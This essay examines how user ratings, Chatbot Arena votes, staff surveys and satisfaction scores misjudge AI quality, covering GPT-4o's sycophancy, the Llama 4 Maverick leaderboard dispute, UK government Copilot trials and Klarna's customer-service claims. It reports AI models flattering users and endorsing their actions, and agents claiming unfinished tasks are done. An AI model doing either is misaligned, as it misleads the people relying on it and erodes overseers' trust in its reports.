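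A chatbot's manner can affect these impressions. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". If a company makes its chatbot friendlier and its satisfaction score rises, some of the gain could come from users being less critical.

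A pleasant manner does not always make people more credulous, however. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its hallucinations. The result may not apply to chatbots that are warm or chatty rather than just polite, or to people asking for advice, who may be less alert than quiz takers.

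### Measuring sycophancy after the withdrawal

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also trained GPT-5 to flatter less by scoring how sycophantic the model's replies were in conversations resembling real ones, and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. A sentence in OpenAI's system card swaps the first two figures, which makes GPT-5 look worse than GPT-4o, but the card's table has them right.

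The card reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after.

If OpenAI's grader detects obvious praise but misses subtler agreement, training on its scores could have removed the praise and left the subtler agreement. The A/B test would confirm the improvement only if it detected sycophancy by a different method, and OpenAI does not say whether it did.

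Outside researchers' measures of flattery have problems too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, but a model that answered at random would have done so in about 50%. The researchers would need to add disputes in which the poster was in the right to show whether the models were flattering people or were poor judges.

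Their test on 3,027 requests for general advice compares the models with people. It divides the number of replies that explicitly endorse the user's actions by the number that explicitly endorse or reject them. Neutral replies and implicit endorsements don't count, so a typical model's rate is based on only 885 replies. People endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 47% higher on average. If that means 47% of 39%, the models endorsed about 57% of the actions. If it means 47 percentage points, they endorsed about 86%. The models endorsed users' actions more often than people did under either reading, and the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in different ways.

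### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new default model flattered less and made fewer factual errors, but many users protested. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 against the most recent version of GPT-4o, rather than the one it had withdrawn in April, it still found GPT-4o considerably more sycophantic.

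The protests show that a model can improve on its published error rates and still become worse for some of the people who use it. They are weak evidence that users prefer a flattering model to an accurate one, because people who protest are even less representative than people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and many of them had other complaints, including the sudden loss of a tool they had built their work around. A writer who liked GPT-4o's prose could reasonably want it back without caring how it did on a test of facts.

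### What user ratings are good for

Those people had noticed something that OpenAI's factuality tests could not have detected. An accurate answer can still be cold, too long, badly organised or useless for the task, and users are often the best judges of that. Developers can also only write tests for failures they have thought of. In April, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy, but early usage and feedback helped reveal it within two days of the release.

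A thumbs-down is probably more informative than a thumbs-up. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even if the user can't say exactly what. A thumbs-up may only mean the user was happy. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find answers worth investigating, and be more careful about rewarding answers that got a thumbs-up. OpenAI does something similar when it builds factuality tests from conversations in which users reported errors.

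User ratings are more useful when they are checked against another measure. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router, which chooses whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers, on measured correctness as well as on users' preferences and when they switch models. A company could similarly check its thumbs-up ratings by having experts review a random sample of the approved answers. If 8% of the sample were wrong, the company could estimate that about 8% of all approved answers were wrong.

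OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users like at first and later regret, but it may not help with flattery they never recognise. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the flattering model, so a company that measured long-term satisfaction by counting returning users might reward the same behaviour again.

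In a more direct change, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' sense that the April model was slightly off could have been enough to stop it.

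## Head-to-head votes on Chatbot Arena

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they would have preferred a competitor's. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and the site uses their votes to produce a public ranking. A high ranking is good advertising, and in April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score that a different version of the model had earned.

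### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". They can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. A regular visitor may still recognise a model by how it writes.

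Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's solution, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model gets one score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

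If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,300, the exponent is −0.25 and A's chance of winning is 1 / 1.562, or 64%. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

Only the differences between scores matter, so a score can't show whether a model's answers are good. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which reanalyses Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes. Under that method, two models could be 100 points apart whether both are terrible or both are excellent.

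A single score also averages over very different prompts, so it can hide large differences between topics. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on movie recommendations. By the formula above, those win rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points.

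### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena was the site's name at the time, and its scores borrowed the scale of the Elo chess rating system. The score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. But Meta released a different version to the public. In the fine print, it described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

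Two days after the release, the site's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They promised to update their rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In these battles, the model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

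The operators then ranked the version that Meta had actually released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version came 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were already fairly old.

Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls the reply somewhat evasive, but notes that the site had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". The score of 1417 may well have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental version, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of it would have got a model that ranked 30 places lower.

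### Testing many versions and publishing one

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a broader problem: companies could test versions of their models privately, see the scores and not have to publish them. The paper combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025.

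Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits the same model five times under different names. Its true score is 1,300, but each copy gets different voters and prompts, so the five scores come out as 1,288, 1,295, 1,300, 1,306 and 1,311. Their average equals the true score, but if the company publishes only the highest, it gains 11 points by luck.

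The bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of votes. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 10 identical versions would then score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on that difference is about 30 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and at least part of that gap is probably real.

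The paper is inconsistent about how much a company could gain by testing several versions of a model. A summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Against an equally good rival, a 100-point gain would imply a 64% win rate, and a 50-point gain would imply 57%.

The operators disputed both the size of the gain and the charge of favouritism. Arena, as the company is now called, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the operators, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that its result depends entirely on the size the researchers assumed for those differences. If one version really is better, the operators think a benchmark should help the developer find it.

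They are probably right about luck, since their 11 points is close to the 14 from the simple calculation. But how fast the gain disappears depends on what happens to the old votes. If the site pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 new ones, half of the bias remains.

Their argument about real differences is weaker. "Better" here means better liked by Arena's voters, so a company that chooses among 27 versions on that basis will tend to pick the one with the most of what those voters reward. A rival that submits one version can't do this. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response skipped this point, because companies that can hide their lower scores have a reason to game the ranking.

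### Unequal access to the votes

Companies also receive conversations from the site, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

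Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would prefer the model. The researchers point out that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena scores, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena-style prompts.

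The operators also said that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, that any company may test several versions, and that they had helped Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, test nine unreleased models in 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, so they had a stake in the dispute, as the operators did.

### What voters reward

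In 2024 the operators began to measure how much the look of a model's answers affected its score. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The calculation estimates each feature's effect on the votes along with the models' scores. If long answers keep winning whichever model writes them, it attributes those wins to length instead of to the model.

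Suppose a model leads a rival by 60 points, and 40 of those come from writing longer answers. Its adjusted lead is 20 points, so it would win about 53% of battles if the two models wrote in the same style.

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so an extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

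After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, so voters had evidently favored them partly for how their answers were presented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better because it is longer, for example when it sets out the steps of a proof. The method can't fully separate that benefit from padding, because nobody randomly assigned the lengths. A trial that showed voters long and short versions of the same answer would give clearer evidence.

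The operators have since found other things that sway votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. In 2026 the site began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases, which are unrelated to the quality of an answer.

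### Whether voters check facts

Chatbot Arena doesn't ask voters to check the answers, and no one has published how often they do. The closest evidence comes from Chiang and colleagues, who had graduate students rejudge a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students did not know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking the answers with a search engine.

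Voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They still conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

That conclusion is too favorable. GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles regardless of who judged them, so judges would agree 67% to 75% of the time by chance, excluding ties. In one comparison, they agreed 72.8% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance.

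The win rates are more informative. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the time with voters and 87% to 89% with the students. Random picks by nearly a fifth of voters would explain the difference, although the students may also have cared more about accuracy. Random votes make the gaps between models look smaller but don't change their order. If voters tend to miss errors in long, confident answers, however, the order can change.

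Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models and so competes with Arena for customers, gives a harsher estimate. It rechecked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had hallucinated a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. It is hard to say how typical these votes are without knowing how Surge chose them or treated ties. But the example is believable, because people also approve of flattering or mistaken answers when they give thumbs ratings.

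### Arena in late 2026

The site became a company in April 2025 and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Investors valued it at $600 million in May 2025 (Wikipedia, *Arena (AI platform)*) and at $3.1 billion in October 2026, when it raised another $200 million (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Its annualised revenue has passed $100 million. Much of the interest in Arena comes from its paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other businesses, which now lets it earn money from the companies it ranks.

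Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test multiple versions in private, as capacity allows, and receive the results privately.

Arena has also tightened other rules. It now labels any score from anonymous testing "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. The rules that LMArena (2025) published after the Llama 4 dispute applied a similar label only if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. A company that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until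 it can test the right one.

The rules on sharing data have become vaguer. In May 2025 the operators promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. The current rules commit them only to sharing "portions" of the data from time to time.

Arena has also added rankings that do not rely on votes alone. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to measure problems such as false attribution and claiming that unfinished tasks are done. Ordinary preference votes could easily fail to reflect either problem.

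Laboratories are still interested in the site. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses it, and in September and October Arena added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is less clear how many laboratories still present their scores as evidence of what users prefer, as Meta did in 2025.

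## Staff surveys in the UK government's AI trials

An employer deciding whether to pay for an AI assistant usually asks its own staff. In late 2024 the UK government gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. They reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, ran its own evaluation and found that staff liked Copilot, but found no firm evidence that they got more done.

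### Where the 26 minutes came from

The figure comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS ran the trial in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. It surveyed staff towards the end and received 7,115 responses. GDS gives no response rate, but the responses equal about 36% of the licences.

GDS asked staff to estimate how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It then averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes, which makes the estimate more cautious. But there was no band for lost time, so anyone Copilot slowed down could only choose the lowest one. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and some of them may have lost time.

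Respondents also used Copilot more than their colleagues. Only 2% of them said they had not used it at all, whereas Microsoft's usage data showed about 20% of licence holders as inactive over the previous 30 days. If inactive staff saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average time saved falls to about 21 minutes. In the extreme case that non-respondents saved no time, it falls to 9 minutes.

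### The department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) has more detail on a smaller group. In November 2024 the department asked nearly all of its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how many hours it took with Copilot and how many they would have expected it to take without it. The diary ended with general questions about satisfaction, usefulness and false information. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

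The department then corrected the time savings in a way that GDS did not. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
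| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the corrected average for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives about 610 hours saved for the week, or 24 minutes per respondent per working day. That is close to GDS's 26 minutes, but the match depends on the corrections, without which the diaries would give about 56 minutes. Both evaluations also rely on staff guessing how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and those guesses could all be too high.

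### Eleven people under observation

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which people had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
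| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users were much faster and more accurate at summarising. In data analysis they were slower and less accurate, although diary keepers had reported saving time on it. Copilot users finished the slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but it was much less accurate. A survey about time would have missed the lower accuracy.

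The observed sessions are too few to confirm or refute the diaries. Each average comes from two or three people, so one skilled Excel user could have changed the result. The department concludes that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, which it takes to suggest that bias had little effect on the time savings. This overstates the agreement, since its own findings conflict with the diaries on two of the four tasks.

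The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the colleagues without licences whom it consulted had not noticed any improvement. But it consulted only six such colleagues and collected little data on productivity gains, which it says were not a key aim, so productivity may still have risen. Some interviewees said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

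### What it means that 22% noticed a hallucination

The department asked, "have you encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact?" Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% did not know. Another 22% skipped the question, and 3% had not used Copilot. Of those who answered yes or no, 34% had noticed a hallucination.

People who noticed false information rarely said they were dissatisfied with Copilot. In the same diaries, 72% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, 19% did not answer, and only two people were dissatisfied. So at least 64 of the 66 people who had noticed false information did not report dissatisfaction. The satisfaction score alone would not show that a fifth of respondents had seen Copilot get something wrong.

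The 22% counts people who noticed a hallucination, not answers that contained one, so someone who noticed one in two months counts the same as someone who noticed one every day. The department's usage data show an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day, or about 45 per user by the time most people filled in the diary. If everyone used Copilot equally and noticed errors independently, 22% would mean one noticed hallucination in about 180 uses. The true rate would then be about 1.1% of uses if staff noticed half of the hallucinations, and 5.5% if they noticed a tenth.

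The share of staff who notice a hallucination depends as much on how often they use the tool as on how often it errs. If staff had used Copilot four times as often, with the same error rate and the same attention, 63% would have noticed one. The kind of use also matters. Interviewees who mostly had Copilot polish their own drafts said they rarely saw hallucinations. Some people did not check outputs thoroughly if they weren't going to share them. For about half of the emails and meeting summaries in the diaries, staff spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot.

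The 22% is a minimum only for the share of respondents who encountered a hallucination, and only if all 66 who reported one were right. Even if they were, comparing this figure with another tool's could make the worse tool look better. Suppose one tool hallucinates in 2% of uses and staff catch a quarter of the errors, while another hallucinates in 4% and staff catch a tenth because its errors are subtler. After 45 uses, about 20% of the first tool's users will have noticed a hallucination, compared with 17% of the second's.

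### A standard questionnaire for perceived reliability

Some of these problems arise because each organisation writes its own question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten standard statements for users to rate after a session with an AI system. The statements cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, whether errors are deceptive, and whether the system responds to correction. Each topic has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which guards against bias from people who agree with everything.

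Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A topic's score is the rating of its favourable statement minus the rating of its unfavourable one, divided by four. For example, a user who agrees (+1) that the answers were factually reliable and disagrees (−1) that the system often made things up gives an accuracy score of 0.5. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

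The researchers tried the scale on 193 people, who each tested two of five chatbots. They had them ask about subjects they knew and also set traps, such as questions about people who do not exist. The average was 0.34 for accuracy but only 0.09 for deceptiveness. In 23% of the ratings, users agreed that the chatbot frequently generated false information, and in 44% they agreed that it presented false information in a confident and misleading way. The same people were rating the same sessions, so changing the wording was enough to nearly double the share of complaints.

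Answers to the ten statements were consistent with one another, and the form took only about four minutes to fill in. But Müller and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with real error rates, and they stress that the scale measures only how reliable a system seems. They say the scale should be renamed or redesigned if its scores correlate with factual accuracy at less than 0.20. Users must also say whether false information "was easy to recognize", and it is unclear how those who saw none should answer.

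The department could have used the scale to compare two tools more fairly, provided that similar staff used both for similar tasks, but not to learn how often either tool was wrong.

### Why staff surveys tend to look good

About 70% of the department's licences went to volunteers and 30% to staff it chose at random. Volunteers returned 82% of the diaries, so roughly 35% of volunteers responded, compared with 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to weight the results. But only about 54 randomly chosen people returned a diary, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also left out any randomly chosen staff who ignored both Copilot and the diary.

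Staff who hoped to keep Copilot also had a reason to describe it favourably. In GDS's survey, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it, and many of the department's interviewees were disappointed to lose their licences when the pilot ended. Neither evaluation shows that anyone exaggerated, but a survey alone could not have detected exaggeration.

Both trials also lacked a proper control group. The department did not survey people before they got Copilot, and it included colleagues without licences only in interviews and observed tasks. When 60% of respondents said Copilot had made them more satisfied at work, the department rightly warned that other things could have affected their answers.

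People's imperfect memory was another source of error, although the diaries reduced it by asking about the current week instead of an average day over three months. Some people still appeared to enter minutes in a field meant for hours, or to combine several tasks into one. The department removed the entries it judged to be mistakes.

Copilot's novelty could have raised or lowered the results. Half of the department's licence holders used Copilot on 8 October, but the average across the pilot's working days was 30%, so some of the early interest may have been curiosity. But interviewees said they tended to use Copilot more as they learned what it could do, so a longer trial might have found larger benefits.

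The government also wanted a good result. GDS ran the trial as part of an initiative to increase the use of AI in the public sector. The day the findings came out, a minister told Parliament that the trial demonstrated "this government's bold commitment" to new technology, according to the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). GDS's list of limitations covers the Christmas holidays, late licences and busy staff, all of which could have reduced the benefits, but not the missing control group or who chose to respond.

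The 26-minute figure then came to sound more certain as it was repeated. In *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, a page advertising an online talk, Microsoft promises to explain how departments "achieved" the 26 minutes, under the label "Independent Evaluation". GDS is independent of Microsoft, but it was evaluating its own trial. A sponsor's interest does not always determine the results, however. The Department for Business and Trade, part of the same government, published much less flattering ones.

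### METR's test of whether people know

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared people's sense of their own speed with measured times. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

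The developers were experts doing their own work, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. This is a strong reason not to treat the 26 minutes as a measurement. The result does not show that Copilot slowed civil servants down, because summarising a meeting is very different from changing a large program that the developer already knows well.

The slowdown found in the first study is now out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools, which Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* says covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so a slowdown can't be ruled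 out for either.

METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true speedup could be much larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time people who ran several AI agents at once, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR is now redesigning the study.

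The follow-up led METR to think that the AI tools of late 2025 probably did make developers faster, but METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. An 18% cut in task time is a speedup of 1.2 times, and a 38% cut is 1.6 times. The survey came later and covered different people, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. But METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier results.

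### GOV.UK Chat, with accuracy and satisfaction side by side

GDS collected better evidence on its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance from the government's website. GDS surveyed users and had experts check the answers.

For the first pilot, in late 2023, GDS invited 1,000 people and analysed 157 survey responses. GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The experts found that the answers fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK requires and included a few hallucinations, though GDS gave no rate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A satisfaction survey alone would have made the chatbot seem closer to ready than it was.

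In November 2024 the Government Digital Service (GDS) started testing an improved version of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with people who use GOV.UK to run a business, according to its post *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS went on to collect more than 26,000 questions in two pilots, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. Its post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) put accuracy at 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

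Reported satisfaction was about the same as in 2023, although accuracy had improved. The survey is too small to show that satisfaction stayed flat. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, which had 641 users, and the published percentages match 33 and 29 of those 45 responses. With this sample, the change in satisfaction since 2023 has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Slow answers may have held satisfaction down. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds per answer on average, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies.

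Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the "inaccurate" ones answered just part of the question. The 90% accuracy rate therefore does not mean that one answer in ten contained a hallucination. The chatbot gave no answer to 12% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy rate covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer.

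Assessors also judged accuracy against GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether answers keep to the retrieved pages, whether GOV.UK supports every fact, and whether anything necessary is missing. As with Pieces' summaries, an answer that repeats a mistake in its source can pass all these checks.

Outsiders have little other evidence of the chatbot's accuracy. GDS used both experts and AI graders, but it does not say how much each contributed to the 90% figure or how often they agreed. GDS claimed in October 2025 that the chatbot was "beating industry standards" in its official record of the system, *GOV.UK Chat*, but kept its test questions private. By March 2026 it described the accuracy as "in line with industry benchmarks", again without naming any. A week earlier, when a member of the House of Lords asked about accuracy,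 a minister cited "independent evaluation" but gave no figure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and announced it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. In the announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot. It gave no new figures, so readers cannot tell whether it meant accuracy, satisfaction or speed.

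## Satisfaction and resolution rates in customer service

Companies that use AI for customer service have far more data than GDS, which had 45 survey responses for its app pilot. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

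### Klarna's claims from 2024 to 2026

Klarna published the first results for its OpenAI-powered customer service assistant in February 2024, after the assistant had been live for a month. Klarna reported that it was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. In its list of results, Klarna described customer satisfaction as "on par with human agents" but did not give either group's score or the number of survey responses.

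The figures of 700 agents and 11 minutes per conversation are hard to reconcile. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents have just under 3 minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, the conversations would need about 2,600 agents. Staff may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may include time in a queue. The assistant may also have received shorter, simpler questions, which would explain part of the drop from 11 minutes to 2.

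In May 2025, after Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He called investing in human support "the way of the future for us", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He clarified the remarks later that month, and *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (Floyd March, 2025) describes the company as adjusting its use of AI rather than abandoning it.

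Klarna stood by its satisfaction claim. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it said there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after the assistant's launch, and in November it again described satisfaction as "on-par" (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). By then, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Siemiatkowski also cited a net promoter score of 73, but that score covers the whole company, including its prices and app.

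Klarna's accounts provide a partial check on the $60 million in savings. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 26%. Costs can rise even if AI saves money, because the $60 million is presumably measured against what Klarna would otherwise have spent. Earlier figures weaken the case for AI as the explanation, because these costs were already falling at a similar rate before the assistant launched. According to Fintech Takes, they fell 16% in 2023, from $287 million to $240 million, and 15% in 2024, the year of the launch, to $203 million.

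In its February 2026 results, Klarna (2026) credited "AI-enabled productivity" and reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee, with 49% fewer staff than in 2022. Both figures could improve even if customer service got worse. Future figures will also need careful reading, because Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) uses the name "Klarna AI-assistant" for a new personal shopping assistant.

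### Easy questions for AI, hard ones for people

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. She said satisfaction scores could still be good because AI takes the simple, repetitive inquiries and the harder ones go to people.

Suppose two-thirds of a company's inquiries are simple and one-third are hard. Human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple inquiries and 75% of those with hard ones, or 85% overall. The company then gives all the simple inquiries to an AI assistant, which satisfies 75% of those customers. The human agents, who now handle only the hard inquiries, also satisfy 75%. The company can truthfully announce that its AI is on par with its human agents, although overall satisfaction has fallen by 10 points and the AI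 scores 15 points lower on simple inquiries than the human agents did.

Handovers from chatbots to human agents distort the comparison further, because a customer frustrated by ten minutes with a chatbot may give the agent a lower survey rating.

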